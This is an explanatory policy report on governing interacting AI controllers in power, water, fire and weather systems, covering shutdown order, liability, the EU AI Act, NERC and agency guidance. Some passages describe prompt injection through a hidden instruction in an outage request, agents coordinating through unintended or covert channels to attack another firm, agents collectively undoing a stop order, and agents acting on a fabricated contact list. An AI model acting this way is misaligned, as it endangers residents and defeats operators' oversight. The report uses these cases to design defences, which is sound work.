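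The software around the agent has to enforce these limits through narrow write permissions, a fixed stopping point and a log, because an instruction in the agent's prompt is not enough. Haufe, citing British and German security agencies, warns that a language model can't reliably distinguish a document's content from an instruction hidden in it. For example, someone could submit an outage request with a hidden instruction to mark it as safe. Haufe also recommends naming a person who can intervene.

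In simulations, Schäfer and Kummerow tested an agent that relieves overloaded power lines by changing connections or transformer settings. If a similar agent only gave advice, an operator might be able to let it act directly by granting it one more permission. The operator should treat that change like the installation of a new system and repeat the joint tests.

### When agents choose tools and contact each other

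The conflict graph can quickly go out of date if agents choose their own tools. In GridMind, developers can register a new tool without changing the core program, and the planning agent will find it. Researchers at the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory described to Khuhro's panel a design in which agents run grid calculations and coordinate by messaging each other.

Suppose a dispatch agent in the river valley can't change the spillway gate, so the graph has no arrow from the agent to the gate. If the agent can message the water agency's agent to ask for a larger release, it still has an indirect link to the gate. Four agents with access to 20 tools have 80 possible links to tools and 12 possible one-way links to each other, and the operator may have recorded only a few of them.

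Anderson recounts in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that in July 2026, OpenAI agents coordinated through unintended channels and attacked another company's systems. The incident happened outside infrastructure control, but it shows that a list of approved message routes can be incomplete.

An operator should block every tool and recipient that isn't on an approved list, and log each use of those that are. Staff can compare the log with the conflict graph and add any missing arrows. They also have to look for places where agents could leave messages for each other, such as shared files, because an ordinary message log would not include these messages.

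### Shutting systems down in order

Switching off one controller changes conditions for the others. For example, the pump and gate with different set points for one reservoir might each be moving 10 cubic metres of water per second, with the pump adding water and the gate releasing it. If staff switch off the gate's controller and the gate closes, the pump keeps adding water, and the level in a reservoir with a surface of 2 hectares at first rises by 1.8 m an hour. If staff stop the pump first, the level falls instead.

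There seems to be no standard order for withdrawing a group of AI controllers. The order below is a proposal for the valley on a day when all the systems are working and staff have time. Staff withdraw a system that pushes towards a limit before the system that holds it back. For example, they withdraw dispatch before the reservoir program, because dispatch may draw too much water without it. They withdraw the forecast last because they and the other programs all use it.

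| Step | System to withdraw | Fallback mode | Check before the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Language-model agents | Read-only access and no messages to other agents | No command from an agent is still in force |
| 2 | Grid dispatch | Automatic generation control, with a schedule set by staff | Line loads are steady and the turbine flow is within the river's limits |
| 3 | Reservoir program | A written table of releases for each lake level and season | A reading at the dam confirms the gate's position |
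| 4 | Fire-risk shutoff | Staff apply written thresholds for wind and dryness | Critical pumps have power or a working generator |
| 5 | Forecast | A forecast from another supplier | Staff are receiving it and know its age |

At each step, staff should have the fallback mode ready before withdrawing the system, then move the equipment gradually to its new setting. The hard limits on gates and the devices that disconnect damaged lines should stay active throughout.

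A dangerous fault changes the order in which staff should withdraw the systems. If the reservoir program is releasing too much water, they should first remove its permission to act and move the gate to a safe setting. Because dispatch is still running, they also have to cap the turbine flow. Staff can withdraw four systems in 24 orders, and a team could simulate all of them. With ten systems there are more than 3.6 million orders, so a larger group needs rules about pairs, such as withdrawing dispatch before the reservoir program.

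Anderson cites research by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond showing that agents may not accept correction as a group even if each one does individually. Suppose staff tell one agent to stop a release, and it does. A second agent then detects that the river is falling and restarts the release. Both would have obeyed an order to stop, but the water keeps flowing. Staff should therefore be able to remove all the agents' write permissions at once, at the equipment.

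Withdrawing the AI systems also returns their work to people. Suppose each hour of manual control requires 60 minutes of work on dispatch, 15 on the reservoir and 45 on shutoffs in a windstorm. If each person can do 45 minutes of work an hour, that takes three people, whereas one person could have supervised the systems by stepping in only for exceptions. The operator would face the kind of staff shortage that stranded San Francisco's robotaxis. Hiring can't fix it in time, since grid control-room staff take one to two years to train, according to Fraunhofer.

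Drills show whether the plan works. Every month, each staff member could run one system by hand for part of a quiet shift. Twice a year, the whole team could practise the full withdrawal in the joint simulator, including a case where a data link fails halfway through. On calm days, they could withdraw one real system at a time. These intervals are a starting point, and the operator should shorten them if staff get slower or make more mistakes between drills.

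The team should also insert known bad proposals into a simulated shift to test how well staff catch errors. If staff catch 16 out of 20, the measured rate is 80%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be between 56% and 94%. The operator would need to combine the results of several drills before relying on the figure.

Staff also need to practice the restart. A controller that has been off for a day may still hold old readings or a backlog of corrections, so staff should clear both before reconnecting it. They can then bring the systems back one at a time in reverse order, starting with the forecast, and keep a tight rate limit on each controller until levels and line loads settle.

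## Assigning responsibility and meeting the law

Shutting systems down in a safe order limits the damage, but someone still has to decide who pays for it and who must make changes. Assigning responsibility is fairly simple when one operator broke a rule. It is harder in a coordination failure, where harm can occur even though every operator followed its own rules.

Suppose the two dams above the town belong to different companies, and each company's licence lets it release 100 cubic metres per second. Both release that much before a storm. The channel can carry only 150, so the town floods, and repairs cost $30 million. To win a negligence claim, residents generally have to show that a company failed to take reasonable care. Each company can reply that it kept to its licence. A court might still decide that a careful company would have phoned the other one first, but the residents couldn't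 count on that.

Assigning cause is just as awkward. Courts usually start by asking whether the damage would have happened without the defendant's action. If either dam had kept its gate shut, the river would have carried 100 and the town would have stayed dry. By this test each company caused the whole loss, so the two shares add up to $60 million for a $30 million flood. Many legal systems deal with this through joint and several liability, which applies only if the companies are liable. It lets residents recover the full $30 million once, from either company, and leaves the companies to divide the cost.

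Under a doctrine called inverse condemnation, California courts have made power companies pay for fires that their equipment started, even without negligence. But in Gantner v. PG&E (2023), the state's supreme court blocked a customer's claim for losses from safety shutoffs, because the lawsuit would have interfered with the regulator's supervision of them. A California power company can therefore expect to pay for a fire started by a live line, but probably not for losses when a shutoff stops a pump. This gives it a financial reason to shut off power even when doing so increases the total expected loss.

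In the European Union, a new product liability directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, and an injured person has to prove a defect but not negligence. Courts deciding whether a product is defective have to consider the foreseeable effect of other products connected to it. A company that sells a gate controller could therefore be liable if the controller reacts dangerously to a common type of forecast feed. The directive covers injuries and damage to private property, but not a power company's lost sales.

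### What operators can settle beforehand

An agreement between operators can fill some of these gaps. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a study that Australia's Gradient Institute wrote for the national government, calls this federated governance, in which several organisations run their systems in a shared environment under common rules and none controls the whole. The study compares this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which is routine despite involving two national regulators and two air traffic control systems. For AI agents, it recommends that the agreement cover disclosure, testing, technical standards and disputes.

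The terms below are one possible draft for the river valley.

| Matter | Possible terms |
|---|---|
| Decision rights | The water agency sets the turbine flow when the river is within 50 cm of its flood level. At other times, the grid operator sets it within a range they agree each week |
| Data sharing | Every 15 minutes, each operator sends its planned actions for the next 24 hours |
| Model updates | 30 days' notice of a change and immediate notice of a fault. Any operator can require a joint test |
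| Joint logs | One clock and one set of equipment names. A third party keeps copies for five years |
| Incident review | Automatic after a flood, and whenever the total flow passes 90% of the channel's limit |
| Compensation | Payment for exceeding an agreed allowance, and a shared fund for harm that no breach explains |

The North American power grid offers a model for assigning decision rights. Under NERC's standards, a reliability coordinator oversees each region, and other grid companies must follow its instructions unless doing so is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements. The valley's operators would also need to specify which job holds each right on every shift, so that people know whom to call at any hour.

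Sharing data can expose control systems to attack. Network diagrams and equipment lists are highly valuable to attackers and stay useful for years, according to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA recommends pushing data out of the control network rather than giving outsiders a lasting connection into it. For example, the water agency could send its planned releases to a shared server, where the grid operator could read them without a connection to the gate controls.

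CISA also advises buyers to make vendors disclose any sign that an AI product can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. That notice goes to the customer, so the agreement must require the customer to pass it on. If a security patch is too urgent for 30 days' notice, the operator could install it at once and keep a tight rate limit on the controller until the group has passed its joint tests.

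CISA recommends that logs include timestamps, inputs and outputs, and an identity for the AI system that can't be mistaken for a person's account. *Risks and Controls* describes an experiment that suggests logs should also record where each claim came from. One AI agent invented a contact list and asked another to use it. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied that it should hold 93 contacts. The other agents took the file as proof that a real list had been corrupted, and they all tried to recover it, even though people repeatedly told them the list had never existed. If those agents had belonged to four companies, each company's log would have shown a sensible response to a message from another company's agent.

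Operators will give a review less evidence if they expect residents' lawyers to use it against them. Aviation deals with this through international rules under which accident investigators look for ways to prevent another accident and leave blame to the courts. The valley's operators could likewise settle payments in a separate process and have an independent chair report on causes within, say, 90 days. Otherwise they may face a dispute like the one that followed the Iberian blackout.

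### Dividing the bill

Operators need to agree before a flood on how to divide compensation, because more than one division could be called fair. Suppose the upper dam releases 120 cubic metres per second and the lower one 60, and the combined flow is 30 more than the channel can carry. If the $30 million in compensation is split equally, each company pays $15 million. If it is split by volume released, the upper dam's company pays $20 million and the lower dam's pays $10 million.

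If the agreement had given the upper dam an allowance of 90 and the lower one 60, the upper dam's owner would pay everything, because only that dam went over. Each company can stay within its allowance by watching its own gauge, without knowing what the other is doing. But the allowances are safe only while the channel can carry 150. If fallen trees reduce that to 130, the town can flood even if both companies keep to their allowances. The shared fund would cover that damage, and the companies could pay into it in proportion to their allowances, 60% and 40%, or $18 million and $12 million for this flood.

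Dividing the loss also weakens each company's incentive to avoid it. Suppose the lower dam has to release water, and the upper company would earn $20 million by releasing too. If the resulting flood costs $30 million and the company pays half, it still gains $5 million, although the valley as a whole loses $10 million. Giving each company a release allowance, and making it pay for all the damage caused by exceeding it, removes that incentive to release.

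An agreement binds only the companies that sign it, so residents keep whatever right to sue they had. Some public bodies, however, have immunity. A 1928 US statute, for example, protects the federal government from many claims over floodwater. Operators in a valley with a federal dam would therefore have to negotiate the government's contribution, because residents might not be able to win it in court.

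### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, these include AI systems intended as safety components in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. One of its examples is an AI system that controls the fire alarms in a cloud computing centre.

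It is less clear how many controllers will count as safety components. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls the category a "narrow gateway", because a system has to meet several conditions together, starting with an intended use as a safety component. The category seems wider in another firm's account, SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, which describes two ways to qualify. The first covers systems meant to prevent harm, such as a flood program. The second covers systems with some other purpose whose failure would endanger people or property. A dispatch program that exists to save money might qualify this way if a fault could send a dangerous surge of water down the river. Both firms were interpreting the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which was issued for consultation,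 so the classification could still change.

The Act covers the four domains unevenly. Its infrastructure category doesn't list weather forecasting or sea defences. A separate category covers AI that dispatches firefighters or decides which emergency they attend first. Systems that only follow rules written by people, such as the one that controls the Maeslant barrier, fall outside the Act's definition of AI, however much damage they could do.

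The Act addresses interaction in three places. The provider of a high-risk system has to document how the system interacts with other hardware and software, including other AI systems. The system has to be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from interaction with people or other systems. After the sale, the provider has to monitor interactions with other AI systems where relevant. These duties are useful, but they mostly fall on the company that supplies one system, which may not know what the customer's neighbours are running, and nobody has to test the systems together. In the case of the two dams, both programs could pass every assessment and the flood could still happen, because it doesn't require either of them to malfunction.

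The National Law Review reports that an amendment known as the AI Omnibus moved the start of the Act's duties for critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Even then, the Act mostly won't apply to systems already in service unless someone significantly changes their design.

### Rules and guidance in the United States and Australia

In the United States, NERC's reliability standards bind the owners, operators and users of the high-voltage grid, and a violation can bring fines of more than $1 million a day. The standards assign duties to organisations, whatever software they use. A grid company that lets an AI controller balance supply and demand still has to keep its area control error within limits.

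The standards handle interaction better than most AI rules do, because reliability coordinators exist to manage it. They have also begun to cover other sectors. Since the Texas blackouts, they have required emergency plans to identify critical natural gas facilities and give them priority when companies cut power. But the standards don't cover local distribution lines, so the circuit that fed the Ventura County water pump fell under state jurisdiction.

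NERC isn't known to have an enforceable standard written for AI controllers. Howard Gugel, its senior vice president for regulatory oversight, has said AI raises new questions about data quality, cybersecurity, staff skills and operational risk. At the launch of a forum he co-chairs, he said he looked forward to work on "appropriate controls" (Riley, *EPRI unveils AI-Power Exchange for high-level stakeholders*).

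CISA's guidance is voluntary. Nine agencies from seven countries wrote it for companies that run operational technology, the equipment and software that monitor or control physical processes. They recommend limiting AI's active control of this technology without a person in the loop, and say language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for it. They also recommend an inventory of AI components and anything that relies on them, which would be a first step toward a conflict graph. They say little about how systems interact, beyond warning that tighter coupling can make cascading failures more likely.

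*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies in four other countries, is guidance on AI agents. It isn't binding either. A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026) notes that the guidance is for organisations that design, develop, deploy and operate agents. The guidance advises organisations to consider simpler solutions for repetitive tasks, including dropping low-value tasks altogether. *Risks and Controls* cites it as an example of work on making a single agent safe.

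States have started with the more basic step of finding out what AI their utilities have. On 17 September 2026, the New York Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to file an inventory of every use of AI in their operations within 60 days, along with their AI policies. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that the commission will compare those policies with accepted frameworks for governing AI. The commission's definition of AI covers systems that only make predictions or recommendations, as well as those that control equipment.

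The New York utilities will then report twice a year, and the commission will use the results to decide what further regulation is needed, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026). The order applies only to utilities the commission regulates, which include private water companies but not municipal systems such as New York City's. It does not cover weather or fire agencies.

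In October 2026, Connecticut's attorney general and consumer counsel petitioned the state's utility regulator for a similar review. WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026) describes their request for details of each system, the level of human oversight and the outside vendors involved. The vendor details could reveal companies that appear independent but run the same software, as with the Australian batteries.

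*Risks and Controls* is the only one of these documents that is mainly about interaction between AI agents. Published in August 2026, it sorts agents by how much governance they share. One organisation may control all of them, several may share an agreement, or the agents may meet in the open with no authority over them. For that last case, the study suggests that an organisation either restrict its agent to narrow goals and few tools or let it deal only with agents that verifiably meet the same voluntary standards. The systems for checking this are not yet widely established, so a valley operator would do better to restrict its agents.

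The study creates no legal duties and covers only agents built on language models, so it excludes a reservoir program trained on river levels. Its main finding still applies to such a program: when systems belong to different organisations, no single organisation's controls cover all of them.

| Rule or guidance | Binding? | Whom it covers | Interaction between systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | From December 2027 | Providers and users of high-risk AI | The provider considers it for one system at a time |
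| NERC standards | Yes | Companies on the high-voltage grid | Between grid companies, and partly with gas suppliers |
| CISA's guidance on operational technology | No | Infrastructure owners and operators | In passing |
| Australian Signals Directorate's guidance on agents | No | Organisations that build or run agents | Cited as work on single agents |
| New York's order | Yes, as a duty to report | Electric, gas and water utilities | No mention in press accounts |
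| *Risks and Controls* | No | Organisations that use language-model agents | Main subject |

### Weather and ocean interventions across borders

If the two dams were in different countries, neither national regulator could settle the matter alone. The same is true when one country tries to change weather or seawater that its neighbours share.

The ENMOD convention, which opened for signature in 1977, bans military or other hostile use of techniques that change the environment by deliberately manipulating natural processes. The ban applies when the effects on another member state are widespread, long-lasting or severe, and any one of these is enough. The negotiators understood "widespread" to mean several hundred square kilometres, "long-lasting" to mean months, or about a season, and "severe" to mean serious or significant disruption or harm to human life, natural and economic resources or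 other assets.

Most disputes fall outside ENMOD because it prohibits only hostile uses and expressly leaves peaceful ones alone. If one country seeds clouds to fill its reservoirs and the country downwind complains of drought, the first can answer that it only wanted water. The convention also would not help if two countries' automated seeding programs had opposite goals, one to build up snow and the other to bring the rain down early to protect crops from hail.

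Proof would be another obstacle. If Rainmaker's figures for its own flights are still in doubt, a country downwind would find it even harder to show how much rain it had lost.

The London Protocol of 1996 bans the dumping of waste and other matter at sea, except for a short list of materials that need a permit. In 2013 its members adopted an amendment on marine geoengineering, which means deliberately manipulating natural processes in the sea in ways that could do harm. So far the amendment lists one technique, ocean fertilisation, in which ships add nutrients such as iron so that plankton grow and absorb carbon dioxide. It would allow this only for legitimate research, with a permit and a risk assessment. Two-thirds of the members must accept the amendment before it takes effect, and by 2025 only a handful had done so.

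Neither treaty covers a sea barrier. Suppose two countries share an estuary, and closing one country's barrier raises the water at the other's port by 20 cm. Because nobody acted with hostility or dumped anything, the countries would have to rely on the general rule that a state must take reasonable care not to cause significant harm across its borders. In a 2010 case about pulp mills on the Uruguay River, the International Court of Justice found that Uruguay should have notified Argentina before authorising the mills, but it didn't find that Uruguay had broken its duty to prevent pollution. A country can therefore win its claim over the lack of notice and still have to accept the project's effects.

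Specific agreements work better. Under the Columbia River Treaty, in force since 1964, Canada built dams with 15.5 million acre-feet of storage and agreed to operate them partly to benefit the United States downstream. In return, it received half of the extra electricity that American dams could produce, and $64.4 million for 60 years of flood protection. The treaty set out who stores water, when, and at what price. Two countries with AI controllers on one river would still need to agree on those terms, and also on giving notice of model updates and keeping a joint log.

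### Four proposals

RAND recommends that regulators require power companies to report any use of AI in the electric system. New York's order is broader and also covers gas and water. But a list of uses can miss how the systems depend on each other. If the power company reports "shutoff planning" and the water company reports "pump scheduling", someone reading both reports won't learn that the pump is on a circuit the power company may shut off. Each entry should also list the settings the system changes, its data sources and its software supplier. The regulator should keep the combined file confidential because it would help an attacker.

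RAND also wants regulators to set up sandboxes for AI that companies plan to connect to the grid. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) gives 2 August 2027 as the date by which each EU member state must have at least one working AI sandbox. Companies in these sandboxes remain liable for damage to other people. The danger for infrastructure is that each company tests its system alone. Regulators would learn much more about coordination failures if the operators of neighbouring systems had to test theirs in the same sandbox.

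Limits on autonomous action are harder to write. Requiring a person to approve every action would overwhelm control-room staff and lose real benefits. RAND modelled a bitterly cold week in Europe and found that AI adjusting heating and cooling in large buildings more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by about 10%. Nobody could approve each of those adjustments. The benefit varies a lot by use, though. Software that shifted demand to cheaper hours had little effect on prices, and automatic control of wind turbines saved almost nothing, so a regulator could require approval for some uses without losing much.

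Limiting each company separately also doesn't cap the total change in demand. If 30 companies may each change their demand by 50 megawatts a minute without approval, together they can change it by 1,500 megawatts in a minute, about as much as Northern Virginia's data centres dropped in 2024. RAND's own simulation is consistent with this, since trouble arose only as more players became free to choose their actions. Regulators would have to set a limit on the total first, then divide it among the companies.

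Other limits concern fairness more than stability. RAND warns that an AI system might divert energy from older, less efficient homes if that improved the grid's performance. Residents of those homes would have good reason to complain, even though no controller had failed. A regulator can rule this out in advance by setting a minimum supply for every household.

The fourth proposal is a cross-sector coordinator, which RAND's recommendations don't include. The coordinator could keep the map of links between power, water, fire and weather systems, order joint tests and investigate failures. It wouldn't need to operate any equipment.

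### Whether existing regulators are enough

Regulators already have engineers, legal powers and long experience of their own equipment. They have also dealt with links between sectors without a special AI law. California will require backup power for critical water pumps, and Texas now maps its electricity supply chain, including gas. These measures work equally well whether a person, a written rule or a learned model cuts the power. Since few AI controllers are known to act on their own in these domains, a new body might spend its first years collecting reports that other agencies already have.

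This argument is weak on timing, because both states acted after disasters, and Texas did so ten years after the 2011 inquiry pointed to the problem. In Texas, one commission regulates electricity and another regulates gas, so neither took responsibility for the list of circuits to cut. A cross-sector body could at least make the two industries timestamp their records using a common clock. It could also include forecasters and fire services, which don't answer to a utility regulator.

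Yet the Texas case also counts against a weak coordinator. The 2011 findings were public, but nobody had the power to make companies act on them. A body that can only recommend would probably have done no better. Riley describes a new forum, run by the Electric Power Research Institute, that aims to reduce fragmentation between regulators, laboratories and international organisations. It is invitation-only and concentrates on the power system, and nothing in its announcement suggests that it can compel anyone.

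A body with full power over every sector would have to make political choices, such as how many hours of blackout to accept to prevent one flooded street, and one bad order could affect every system at once. The better option for now seems to be a small body that can demand information, require joint tests and set a deadline for fixing a dangerous link between systems, while sector regulators choose the fix and enforce it.

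New York could cheaply test whether a separate body is needed. Its commission will soon hold AI inventories from electric, gas and water companies. If its staff compare the three sets and find links that the companies missed, other states will have a reason to make similar comparisons that include fire and weather agencies. If the staff find almost nothing after a couple of years of reports, a separate body would be hard to justify.
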